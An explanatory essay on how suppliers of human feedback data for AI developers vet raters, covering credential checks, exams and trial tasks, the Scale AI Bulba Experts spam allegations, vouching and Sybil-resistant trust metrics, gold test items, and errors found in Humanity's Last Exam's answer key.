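A credential can also be authentic, current and held by the right person but cover the wrong subject. A lawyer licensed in New York may practise almost any kind of law there, so the licence doesn't distinguish a tax lawyer from a divorce lawyer. A dermatologist's registration is weak evidence that she can judge a dose of chemotherapy. The W3C uses the term "fitness for purpose" for whether a credential suits its intended use. To check this, a supplier has to record each rater's specialty, country and recent practice and compare them with the task. A qualification for rating would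 need to be narrower than almost any that universities and regulators issue.

### Interviews, exams and trial tasks

Suppliers can fill part of this gap by testing applicants on the work itself. The cheapest way is an automated video interview, in which software presents the questions, then transcribes and scores the answers. Applicants can take it at any hour. But it may favour a fluent speaker over a better-informed one, and the software must be accurate enough in the specialty to detect subtly wrong answers. A human interviewer from the same field can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds rehearsed.

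A subject exam is easier to score consistently, but the pass mark and the rules on retakes strongly affect who passes. Suppose an exam has 20 questions with four options each and a pass mark of 14. An applicant who knows ten answers and guesses the rest has about a 22% chance of passing. With three attempts on fresh questions, that rises to about 53%. Raising the pass mark to 16 would cut the chance on a single attempt to about 2%, but an expert who answers each question correctly 85% of the time would then fail 17% of the time, up from 2% at the lower mark. A longer exam with few retakes would separate the two applicants better than a higher pass mark.

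In a trial task, the applicant does a sample of the real work under the real instructions and a senior expert reviews it. This can reveal problems that a licence or an exam would not, such as an excellent cardiologist ignoring the scoring guide. It is also the most expensive test, because it takes the time of senior experts, who are the supplier's scarcest people.

ByteDance screened experts with an exam and a trial for *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks for evaluating AI models. It found the experts through direct registration, referrals and outside suppliers. About 61% were affiliated with leading Chinese universities, and all had at least three years of practical experience. Together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. Each candidate first took an exam in their own field, then labelled or wrote trial tasks under the same instructions as the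 main project. At least one senior annotator in the field reviewed the trial work. Reviewers returned substandard work for revision or rejected it, and the team excluded people whose work remained weak or inconsistent.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a CV showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those accepted had 14 years of experience on average, at employers such as Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Massachusetts General Hospital.

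The two teams saw the exam answers, trial work, interviews and quiz results for themselves, but it is less clear how they knew about the licences and careers. ByteDance's account of recruitment gives the number of licences but does not mention anyone confirming them with a regulator. OpenAI's background check may have done more, but the term can cover anything from a search of criminal records to a call to every former employer, so it is hard to know how much of those 14 years anyone confirmed.

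Medical evaluations often rely on stated qualifications too. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) used three registered general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience to compare AI answers to questions about medical images. The selection criteria covered experience, board certification and expertise in general medicine, and the doctors had standardised training before they began. Their background suits many questions, but a radiologist would be a better judge of a difficult scan. At least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer, but if each doctor had to choose between two answers, that would happen even if all three were guessing.

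People who pass an entrance test may still produce work that needs review. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, selected, trained and examined panels of experts to write 2,100 prompts for evaluating Russian-language models. Reviewers still returned 16% of the first drafts for not fitting the required task type or difficulty level.

### Leaked exams and AI help

An exam stops working once applicants can get the answers in advance. This is a particular risk for large suppliers, because thousands of people sit the same tests and many of them talk to one another online. Project materials can leak as well. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could open, including some that anyone could edit. They contained internal instructions and training data,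 and at least seven were confidential manuals for Google projects. Someone who had studied a project's manual would have a large advantage in its exam, whatever they knew about the subject.

A supplier can detect a leak by mixing a few new questions into every exam. If applicants start to do much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. A large question bank and a different trial task for each applicant also help. These measures do little against an applicant who gets answers from an AI model, because the model can answer new questions too.

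On ByteDance's tasks, the best model scored 66% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored almost 85% in finance. These were open-ended professional tasks, which are harder to fake than a multiple-choice exam, and models have improved since. An applicant who knew little about finance could probably submit a model's answer to a trial task and satisfy many reviewers.

Remote interviews have a similar weakness because software can transcribe the questions and display suggested answers on the applicant's screen. Asking applicants to share their screen or add a second camera makes this harder. It might work better to discuss the trial task, asking why the applicant rejected a particular answer or what would change their mind. Applicants can still get replies from live help, but they have to understand them well enough to answer the next question. Someone else may also take the interview in the applicant's place,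 as paid helpers have done for North Korean workers, so the supplier should compare the interviewee's face with the one from the identity check.

A supervised test centre would prevent nearly all of this, but like in-person identity checks, it would be practical only for a small group of specialists.

### The Bulba Experts program

Scale AI was accused of neglecting far more basic checks than these. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a fiercely critical blog post, says the company presented itself as a premium source of data from highly qualified specialists. Its Bulba Experts program, which helped train Google's AI systems, was supposed to use experts in the relevant fields. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the program and spoke to former workers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes what the magazine found.

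According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The term covered gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by GPT models. A former contributor told Inc. that "they just hired everybody who could breathe," even though the work often called for advanced degrees that many people on it did not have.

A second former worker had managed a queue at Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, and reviewed and approved contributors' work. This person said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that there were no background checks. The manager also recalled that the team that assigned workers once added 800 spammers to the queue, and they spammed every task.

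Landymore adds that Scale AI's memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Some of the people Scale AI caught came back by using a VPN. Blocking countries is a poor substitute for checking degrees, since it excludes doctors in Kenya as well as spammers and doesn't stop unqualified people in other countries.

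A Scale AI spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. *AI Management* (2025), a blog post that quotes the Inc. article, names the spokesperson as Joe Osborne.

That statement responds to only part of the accusation. Removing spam before delivery could have protected Google from gibberish, but it would have done much less to stop a contributor with no legal training from submitting clear, plausible and wrong answers about contracts, which don't look like spam. The statement doesn't cover whether anyone checked degrees. The evidence that nobody did comes from unnamed former workers. The queue manager was in a good position to judge the quality of the work but might not have known about any checks another team made at sign-up. It isn't known how many unqualified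 people's labels Google received, or whether those labels affected its models.

### Do credentials predict good labels?

If laypeople with clear instructions could do the work as well as experts, missing degrees would matter only as a breach of contract. One way to test this is to have both groups judge the same items. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) did this with 60 examples of emotional support from AI models, rated on three qualities called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

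| Quality | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between the average lay and average expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Averaging removes some of each rater's quirks, so if laypeople judged as experts do, the figures on the right should have been higher than those on the left. For Soothe and Reframe they were clearly lower. But there were only sixty examples, and the 95% confidence interval for the experts' agreement on Reframe (0.39 to 0.85) includes the lay figure, so only the result for Soothe is reasonably firm. On Endorse the experts barely agreed with each other, so a developer would probably gain little by paying for their credentials.

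The comparison also assumes that the experts are right, but whether they are depends on what the label is for. Lay ratings may be better evidence of whether an answer would comfort an ordinary user, though a clinician may be better at judging whether that comfort is good for the user.

Some tasks on specialist subjects don't need a specialist. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency* (2026) used professional annotators with a bachelor's degree and at least two years of annotation experience, and confirmed their competence in a pilot. Two of its seven tasks were medical, but the researchers judged that they required no medical expertise because the instructions relied on explicit patterns in the text. At least four annotators chose the same label for 80% of the items in one medical task and 61% in the other. The second task also had the highest share of items with no single most common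 label, at 5%. The researchers' reasoning is plausible, but agreement among the annotators can't confirm it, because people who lack the same knowledge may make the same mistake.

Credentialed people also differ from one another. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) had six medical experts each judge 200 answers, including 15 control items for measuring agreement, and removed one of the six as an outlier. A medical background evidently didn't guarantee consistent labels, although 15 items is a weak basis for excluding anyone. If six equally good doctors each had an 80% chance of matching the majority on each item, there would still be about a 31% chance that at least one would match it on nine or fewer of the 15.

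In the same study, a senior physician examined 74 cases in which the human experts and an AI judge had disagreed. The experts tended to focus on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while AI judges relied more on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference answer. People without medical training might well make the same mistake, because they too would have little besides the wording to go on.

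Developers can rely less on any one expert by buying several opinions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), combining physicians' ratings settled most questions about whether an answer was correct, but the physicians agreed less about how difficult the questions were. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare work from their own occupations, often for more than an hour per comparison. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so a supplier that dismissed every expert who disagreed with a colleague would soon lose most of them.

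Credentials seem to predict better labels mainly when raters need knowledge beyond the instructions to notice errors. They are too coarse to rank individual specialists, and a reviewed trial task is probably a better guide to who will do the job well. A supplier could test this by comparing each rater's credentials, exam score and trial result with their later errors. It would also have to give some low-stakes work to people who narrowly failed, to find out whether they do just as well as those who passed.

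## Vouching by other experts

In vouching, an existing member of a pool states that a newcomer is real or competent. The member may have watched the newcomer work for years, while an exam only tests what an applicant knows on one afternoon. A hospital pharmacist, for example, knows which doctors on her wards prescribe carefully and which ones she has to telephone about their prescriptions, although they all hold the same licence. If a supplier needs people to judge AI answers about drug doses, her opinion of these doctors could be more useful than checking their diplomas again.

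### What a vouch asserts

A person vouching for a newcomer can make three claims: that the newcomer exists, that the voucher knows them, and that they are competent in some subject. The voucher may have grounds for some of these claims but not others. Someone who compares a stranger's face with a passport at a conference can confirm that the person exists, but learns nothing about their work. A neighbour of twenty years may not know whether the newcomer understands contract law. A journal editor who has read a reviewer's reports for a decade may have good reason to think highly of him, even if she has never met him.

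A form with a single box for "I recommend this person" mixes these claims together. It would be better to ask how the voucher knows the newcomer, what work of theirs the voucher has seen, and which subjects the recommendation covers. The pharmacist could recommend a doctor's prescribing but not his surgery. She also can't tell whether he has a second account, so her recommendation can't replace a search for duplicate accounts.

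*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, distinguishes the qualifications workers gain elsewhere from the experience and social relations they gain by using a platform. Vouches can draw on either. A professor may know that a former student is good at organic chemistry but has probably never seen her rate a chatbot's answers. A reviewer who has corrected 200 of her labels has seen that work but knows her only through her account, and would be vouching for the renter if she had rented it out.

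### Referrals, endorsements and signed keys

Among data suppliers, vouching mostly takes the form of referrals. ByteDance found some of the experts for *Xpertbench* through peer referrals. These experts had to pass the same exam and trial task as everyone else, so a bad referral wasted little more than an exam sitting. In its account of recruitment, ByteDance doesn't say how many experts were referred, what referrers had to know, or whether they risked anything.

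arXiv is an online repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, often before peer review. First-time submitters used to need only an email address at a reputable institution. Since 21 January 2026, they have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Jones, 2026, *arXiv cuts down on AI slop*). Mathematicians may instead get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted (arXiv, *Math Endorsement*).

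arXiv's endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the field, all between three months and five years old. They must either know the newcomer or see the paper the newcomer wants to submit. They should check that the paper suits the subject area and refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, but they needn't read the paper closely or confirm that it is correct. An endorser therefore vouches only for the newcomer's minimal competence. Endorsers risk little because arXiv keeps their decisions private, though it can suspend their right to endorse.

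Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that AI had generated a large share of the fraudulent submissions, and that the rule was mostly meant to discourage unskilled beginners. Endorsers who see only a draft may struggle to spot such papers. According to Data & Society's *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, a meaningless paper can now be so polished and full of citations that only careful reading exposes it. In *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*, Monperrus says he asks strangers who want his endorsement for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review. That is an understandable way to save time, but a supplier whose experts did the same would be getting a model's opinion along with theirs.

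Submissions to arXiv have kept growing under the new rule. Data & Society reports 26,000 for September 2025, then a record, and Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 for September 2026, eight months after the rule took effect. The rule may still have kept many beginners out, because these totals don't show how many would have submitted without it. But endorsement doesn't limit how much people submit once they are admitted, and Boboris describes a sharp rise in submissions per author. On 1 October arXiv introduced an updated rate limit for all submitters. A feedback supplier might need a similar limit in case a properly vouched expert starts using AI to submit as much as ten people would.

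In the PGP web of trust, a vouch covers only identity. PGP is an encryption program from 1991, and its users need to know that a public key belongs to the person named on it. They sign one another's keys, ideally after meeting and checking identity documents, and a careless signer risks only their reputation. With GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, users separately record how far they trust each acquaintance to check other people's keys, so a user can be certain that a key is Anna's and still ignore every key Anna has signed. By default, GnuPG accepts a stranger's key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it.

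Suppliers could copy this separation. A skilled chemist may be a poor judge of other chemists, or too kind to refuse a friend, so a supplier should track how well each member's recommendations turn out separately from the quality of the member's own work.

### What Douceur proved

PGP has no central office that issues identities. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, concluded that without a trusted central authority, one person can always pose as many people, except under unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's resources and about coordination among the participants.

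His model is a network of computers whose only information about one another comes from messages. A computer can test a newcomer directly by giving it a task that uses up its resources, such as a hard puzzle. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one and create any number of identities. Entrance exams have the same weakness, because without an identity check one good chemist could pass a chemistry exam under many names.

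Vouching can make the problem of fake identities worse. Suppose a network admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch. Douceur showed that q dishonest members can then admit an unlimited number of fake identities, and so can a single attacker who gets q accounts past the original test. If q is three, three bad accounts can vouch for a fourth, then a fifth, and so on. Raising q to ten only means the attacker must start with ten accounts.

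Even if every voucher is honest, an attacker can obtain multiple identities when members test newcomers at different times. The attacker can show a different name to each group of q members, where q is the number of vouchers a newcomer needs, and each group will vouch for the name it tested. With 900 honest members and q at three, an attacker with the resources of one ordinary participant can obtain 300 identities.

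A feedback supplier is a central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out that it can stop people from holding several identities. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for an authority to ensure that everyone gets exactly one identity. The supplier still needs document and face checks, or something like personhood credentials. If it accepts three vouches instead of those checks, it has the problem that Douceur described.

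### Limiting the trust a vouch can carry

Counting vouches fails because people can use fake accounts to add more of them. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) worked out the limit on how well any method of evaluating vouches can resist attack, and found a practical method that reaches it. Their method treats trust as flowing through a network, like water through pipes of fixed width. Levien later used the idea for Advogato, a website for free-software developers.

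Advogato's method has four steps:

1. The operator chooses a few trusted starting members, or seeds. C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric* lists four of them.
2. Every account gets a capacity, which is highest for the seeds and falls with distance from them.
3. An admitted account uses one unit of trust for itself and can pass the rest of its capacity to the accounts it has vouched for.
4. Software finds the flow that admits as many accounts as possible without exceeding any account's capacity.

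Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 fake accounts that all vouch for one another, and persuades five honest members to vouch for one fake account each. Under a rule that admits anyone with three vouches, every fake account gets in, because each has at least 999. Under Advogato's rule, trust can reach the fake accounts only through the five honest members. If each of those members can pass on ten units of trust, at most 50 fake accounts get in, and fewer if the members have also vouched for real people who need some of the units. Creating another 9,000 accounts doesn't raise that limit. To get 100 in, the attacker has to persuade five more honest members to vouch for fake accounts.

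SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), both by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, achieve a similar limit without a central list of seeds. Each member sends out random routes that pass from acquaintance to acquaintance, and accepts a newcomer whose routes meet its own. Routes from two honest members usually meet, while routes from fake accounts mostly stay among the fake accounts because few links connect them to honest members. The number of fake accounts accepted therefore depends on the number of those links, not on how many accounts the attacker creates. The number accepted per link grows roughly with the square root of the network's size in SybilGuard, but only with its logarithm in SybilLimit. In its designers' experiments with a network of a million members, SybilLimit accepted about 200 times fewer fake accounts than SybilGuard.

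EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, divides trust instead of capping it. Each member's outgoing trust adds up to one, so someone who vouches for more people gives each of them less. The scores satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where t is the list of members' scores, C records how each member divides their trust, p is the starting members' share and a is the fraction of trust that returns to them at every step. Take 10,000 members, set a at 0.15, and let five members with average scores each give a tenth of their trust to the 1,000 fake accounts. However the fake accounts then vouch for one another, their combined score is at most about that of 2.8 average members. The attacker could still concentrate that score in two accounts and lift both above the average, so the method limits the attack without preventing it.

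### Do the assumptions hold for raters?

These methods work only if fake accounts have few links to honest members. On Renren, a Chinese social network, Yang and colleagues found in 2011 that most fake accounts had linked to ordinary users and not to one another. If each of the attacker's 1,000 accounts had its own honest voucher, a flow limit could admit them all. People accept friend requests more casually than they would vouch for a colleague's knowledge of chemistry, so links to fakes should be rarer in a pool of experts. But people already offer rater accounts for sale online for $70 or less, and a vouch would probably cost less, since the seller keeps their account.

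The starting members also have to be trustworthy. Scuttlebutt's *Using Trust in Open Networks* notes that Advogato and EigenTrust both depend on these members to detect groups that inflate their own standing. A supplier can check trustworthiness more easily than an open website can, because it can meet a few dozen experts in person before making them starting members.

Scuttlebutt also warns that trust doesn't always carry over from one person to the next. If a competent member's vouch is right 90% of the time and an incompetent member's vouch is worthless, a chain of four vouches reliably leads to a competent person only about 66% of the time. A supplier should therefore keep chains short, especially for claims about expertise.

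The assumption that honest people are all well connected is the one most likely to hurt them. Suppose 200 doctors in Kenya know one another well, but only five of them know anybody in a supplier's pool. The software can't tell them from the attacker's accounts, because both are close groups with five links to everyone else, so it will admit at most 50 of the doctors. The supplier can fix this by making a few Kenyan doctors seeds, but it first has to notice that Kenyan doctors are missing.

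Even a genuine, well-placed member can sell their account or lose control of it. *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a blog post, describes an attacker who controls one high-capacity account and many low-capacity ones. The attacker uses the high-capacity account to vouch for the others, which raises their capacities by bringing them closer to the seeds. According to the post, the trust gained grows with the square of the attack's cost. Matt Brubeck replied in a comment that this depends on how one interprets the attack model. A supplier could avoid the dispute by fixing each member's capacity in advance instead of recalculating it from their position.

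### Paid vouches and closed circles

A flow limit reduces the damage from bad vouches but gives nobody a reason to vouch honestly, and referral bonuses can encourage dishonesty. If a supplier pays $200 for every recruit who passes the entrance exam, members have an incentive to recommend anyone who might pass and to tell them what is on the exam. Paying the bonus after three months of good work is safer, though a referrer who also reviews the recruit's work could still make it look good.

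Vouching also makes it hard for outsiders to get in. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that the site originally relied on its users' concern for their reputations, because early users were professional researchers who would be embarrassed by bad papers. He says that moderators still often know the people involved and that new authors get a closer look. This is quick and easy for a community whose members know one another, but someone who knows none of them has to ask strangers to vouch for them, and at least one astronomer refuses all such requests for lack of time.

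An independent researcher complained to arXiv about this in January 2026. According to the researcher's *Open Letter* (2026), arXiv did not respond to the substance of the criticism, and answered a request for a disability accommodation with "we cannot make exceptions". This is only the researcher's side. But the researcher also proposed a provisional route with internal review for people without an endorser, which is reasonable and which a feedback supplier could adopt fairly easily.

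Members also tend to recommend people who think as they do. A pool of psychotherapists might have founders who all belong to one school, in a profession divided evenly between two. If nine in ten vouches go to members of the voucher's own school, the first recruits will be 90% from the founders' school and the next group 82%. The imbalance shrinks slowly, and a supplier that needs 200 therapists will probably stop recruiting long before it disappears. The resulting labels may agree closely, so a supplier that measures quality by agreement could mistake a shared bias for expertise. Recruiting by vouches would be a bad idea for questions on which the developer wants the public's opinion.

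### Penalties, limits and audits

One remedy is to punish members whose recruits cheat. Suppose a supplier detects one bad vouch in five and closes the account of the member who gave it. A member who expects to earn another $2,000 on the account would lose $400 on average by selling a bad vouch, so an offer of $50 isn't tempting. But someone who plans to leave next week and has only $100 of work left would lose $20 on average, so the same offer is tempting. Suppliers could reduce this risk by accepting vouches only from people with plenty of current work.

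Harsh penalties also discourage honest experts from vouching. If one in twenty of the people they recommend in good faith turns out badly, the same rule costs them $20 per vouch on average. They get nothing in return, so many would sensibly stop. Taking away the right to vouch, as arXiv can, is a milder penalty and probably a better one for a first mistake.

Limiting each member to a few vouches a year caps the harm one bad member can do, and may make members more careful about whom they vouch for. It also makes members who sell vouches harder to catch. If a supplier re-examines a random 20% of vouched newcomers in live interviews, a member who has sold five vouches has a 67% chance of having at least one buyer re-examined. With a limit of two vouches, the chance falls to 36%. Most suppliers would probably still gain from a limit, because two bad raters are easier to deal with than five.

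Audits take less extra work on a project that already reviews its work. Senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks in *Xpertbench*, and a supplier that reviews at that rate can learn whose recruits do badly just by recording who vouched for whom. A poor record based on only a few recruits can be bad luck, however. If 10% of all recruits turn out badly, a member with four recruits has about a 0.4% chance of seeing three or more fail through bad luck alone. Among 5,000 such members, that would happen to about 18, so the supplier should examine a member's vouches before punishing that person for a poor record.

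No supplier of AI feedback appears to have published a test of these remedies or figures on how often members sell vouches. It is also unclear whether referred raters make fewer errors than other raters with the same exam score. The trust-flow methods come from research on public keys, file sharing and social networks, where a link between two people is not evidence that either has expertise in a field such as law. For now, it is safer to use vouches to give applicants an earlier exam place than to let vouches replace the exam. Applicants who know nobody in the pool should also be able to take it.

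## Testing raters with questions whose answers are known

Exams and vouching give evidence about a rater before the work starts, but a rater who passes may later stop reading carefully or hand the account to someone else. Suppliers therefore mix gold items, which are tasks whose correct answers they already know, into the ordinary work. A rater's score on these items estimates the quality of their other labels. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call this the most common method of quality control in crowdsourcing, the practice of splitting a large job among many people online.

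The estimate can be badly wrong if the supplier's own answers are wrong, or if raters can tell which items are gold.

### The life of a gold item

One way to make a gold item is to add an error to a good answer. A pharmacist might take a sound reply about a medicine, change the dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, and pair the altered version with the original. Two other experts should then judge the pair without seeing the pharmacist's choice. If either still disagrees with the pharmacist after discussion, it is safer to drop the item, because raters who share that view would lose marks unfairly.

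The item is then mixed into the ordinary work, where it should look like the other items. Checco and colleagues add that raters should seldom see the same item twice, and that the correct answers should be spread evenly across the options. If A were correct in eight out of ten gold items, someone who always clicked A would score 80%. Meeting these requirements takes a large and varied set of gold items, which is expensive because experts have to write them and the supplier pays raters for answers that add nothing new to the data.

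By default, the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight gave each worker a quiz of ten gold questions, whose answers were already known, followed by pages of ten tasks that each included one gold question. Workers had to get at least 70% of the gold questions right to count as trusted. That is a low bar, since someone guessing on ten two-choice questions has a 17% chance of reaching it.

A supplier can respond to a low score with a warning, more training or removal. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, describe training in which workers answer practice questions until they reach a set standard. They warn that the choice of examples can bias the later work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* examined gold questions that workers know about, in tasks where effort can vary, such as marking the objects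 in an image. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards maintained quality better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. But a worker who learns the result of a gold question also learns that it was gold, so the supplier can't use it on that person again.

The supplier must also decide what to do with the labels that a failing rater has already submitted. If one task in twenty is gold, the rater will have done about 190 ordinary tasks by the tenth gold item. The supplier could have other people redo the tasks the rater has done since last doing well on the gold items.

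Each test question eventually has to be retired. If weak raters suddenly start getting it right, it has probably leaked. The supplier should recheck the answer if the best raters keep getting the question wrong.

### Open tests, hidden items and audits

In an open qualification test, raters know that every question counts, so the score reflects what they can do when they try or have help. Hidden items are better evidence of how they normally work. A rater who scores 95% in the open test and 65% on a long run of hidden items probably either has the knowledge but isn't using it, or isn't the person doing the work.

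In an audit, a senior reviewer picks finished tasks at random and judges them again, ideally before looking at the rater's answer. Nobody has to prepare anything in advance, and the rater can't know which tasks the reviewer will pick. Audits also check the labels that the developer will use. Their main drawback is that they take up experts' time, and the reviewer can also be wrong.

### How many items are enough?

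Take a test with ten two-choice items and a pass mark of eight. If a rater gets each item right with probability p, and the items are independent, the chance of passing is

P(8 or more right) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The 45 is the number of ways to choose which two items the rater gets wrong. The table compares this test with a 40-item test that has the same 80% pass mark.

| How often the rater is right | Chance of passing 10 items | Chance of passing 40 items |
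|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% | 0.01% |

Ten items are enough to stop most guessers, but a rater who is right 70% of the time still passes more than a third of the time. That rater makes three times as many mistakes as one who is right 90% of the time. Forty items separate the two far better, but if an item takes ten minutes and a specialist earns $50 an hour, the test costs about $333 per person instead of $83. If the supplier hides the forty items among ordinary tasks at a rate of one in twenty, the rater will do 800 tasks before the result is known.

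A sequential test uses fewer questions by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To tell raters who are right 90% of the time from those who are right 70% of the time, the supplier starts with even odds that a rater is the better kind. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 9/7, or about 1.29, because the better kind is that much more likely to give one. Each wrong answer divides the odds by three, because the weaker kind is three times as likely to give one. The supplier passes the rater if the odds reach 19 to 1 and fails the rater if they fall to 1 to 19. This limits the chance of failing a better rater to about 5%, and likewise the chance of passing a weaker one.

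A rater who makes no errors passes after 12 items, and one who gets the first three items wrong fails immediately. On average, a guesser takes about eight items, and the raters who are right 90% or 70% of the time take roughly 20 to 25. A fixed-length test would need about 40 items to be as reliable. Raters who are right about 80% of the time take longest, so the supplier needs to set a maximum length and have a reviewer read the work of anyone who reaches it.

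Removing anyone whose running score drops below 80%, without calculating how likely a good rater is to score that low by chance, would be a mistake. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 10% chance of getting the first item wrong, and would then be removed with a score of zero.

A good rater who has a 5% chance of failing each round of testing has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten rounds. Later rounds should therefore require stronger evidence before anyone loses work.

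### Preferences without a right answer

Gold items work best for factual questions, but many preference questions have no correct answer. Suppose careful raters tend to split 60 to 40 between two answers. If the supplier treats the majority's choice as correct, two in five careful judgments will count as errors. A careful rater who must match the majority on at least eight of ten such items would pass only about 17% of the time.

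Suppliers can avoid this by using only pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, such as one that ignores half of the request. Careless raters will often fail these items. But passing them is weak evidence of good judgment in close cases, which are mostly what developers want people for.

Another approach is to add a question with a checkable answer to a subjective task, an idea Checco and colleagues credit to Kittur, Chi and Suh. A rater might have to say which of two replies mentions the deadline for a refund before choosing the better one. Anyone who gets this right has probably read both replies. A supplier can also show the same pair again a week later with the positions swapped. A rater who picks the left-hand reply both times may have changed their mind, but one who does so on eight pairs out of ten is probably not reading the replies.

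None of these methods shows whether a rater has good taste, and for some purposes the supplier shouldn't try to find out. In Coyne's authority model, raters act as a representative public, so gold items should test only attention. Otherwise the supplier would remove people for holding minority opinions. When the supplier does need to measure judgment but has no agreed answers, it has to compare raters with one another.

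### When the expert key is wrong

Specialist questions usually have right answers, but the supplier may not know them. The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. It was made to test AI models rather than raters, but its organisers built the answer key much as a supplier would build an expert gold set. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 experts, attracted partly by a $500,000 prize pool, wrote the questions and answers. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave feedback, but the organisers did not expect them to check every solution in full.

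The organisers also wanted questions that AI models could not answer, so they considered a question only if several leading models had first got it wrong. This filter makes wrong answer keys more common in the final set. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have a wrong key. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions also remain, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

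In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, with the help of independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

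The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI reported lower figures. In their review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions also came from the question writers' own experiments, so reviewers could not reliably check them against published literature. The two organizations estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, after two rounds in which students from leading US universities worked through samples of 200 questions.

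The organisers have an obvious interest in reporting a low figure, but their argument for using several reviewers is sound. Even by their count, about one in six answers is disputed, although the set passed expert review twice.

They have since invited the public to report errors, corrected or removed questions, and announced a version they will update regularly. At Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *HLE-Verified*. They had outside specialists check each question and answer, compared the answer key with repeated attempts by several AI models, and left the decision to their own experts. They kept 668 items unchanged. For faulty items that could be repaired, two independent teams proposed corrections and a final reviewer settled the wording. This produced 1,143 revised items, some of which needed only a better explanation. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

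One of the faulty items concerned a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was "less than always", because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The corrected answer is "always", because the question was about the method, not the hardware. An engineer who had run such a system might reasonably have given the original answer, so the item is a poor test of expertise.

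The corrections changed the models' scores a lot. On items whose question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. This is good evidence that the old key marked right answers wrong, but the increase probably overstates the effect of those errors. The team used disagreement with AI models to help find suspect items, so items that the models had answered correctly were more likely to be corrected.

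A similar key would wrongly exclude many human experts. Suppose 18% of the answers in the key to a two-choice test are wrong. A specialist who is right 90% of the time will then agree with the key only about 76% of the time. The specialist's chance of passing the ten-item test falls from 93% to 54%. On the 40-item test, it is only 33%, because a longer test measures agreement with the flawed key more precisely.

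Suppliers can catch many such errors by leaving new items unscored at first and checking how their best raters answer them. Raters should also be able to challenge an item and give a reason. If the challenge succeeds, the supplier should rescore everyone who answered the item, including raters it has already removed. Suppliers should keep items like the 689 uncertain ones out of the gold set.

### Recognising and sharing gold items

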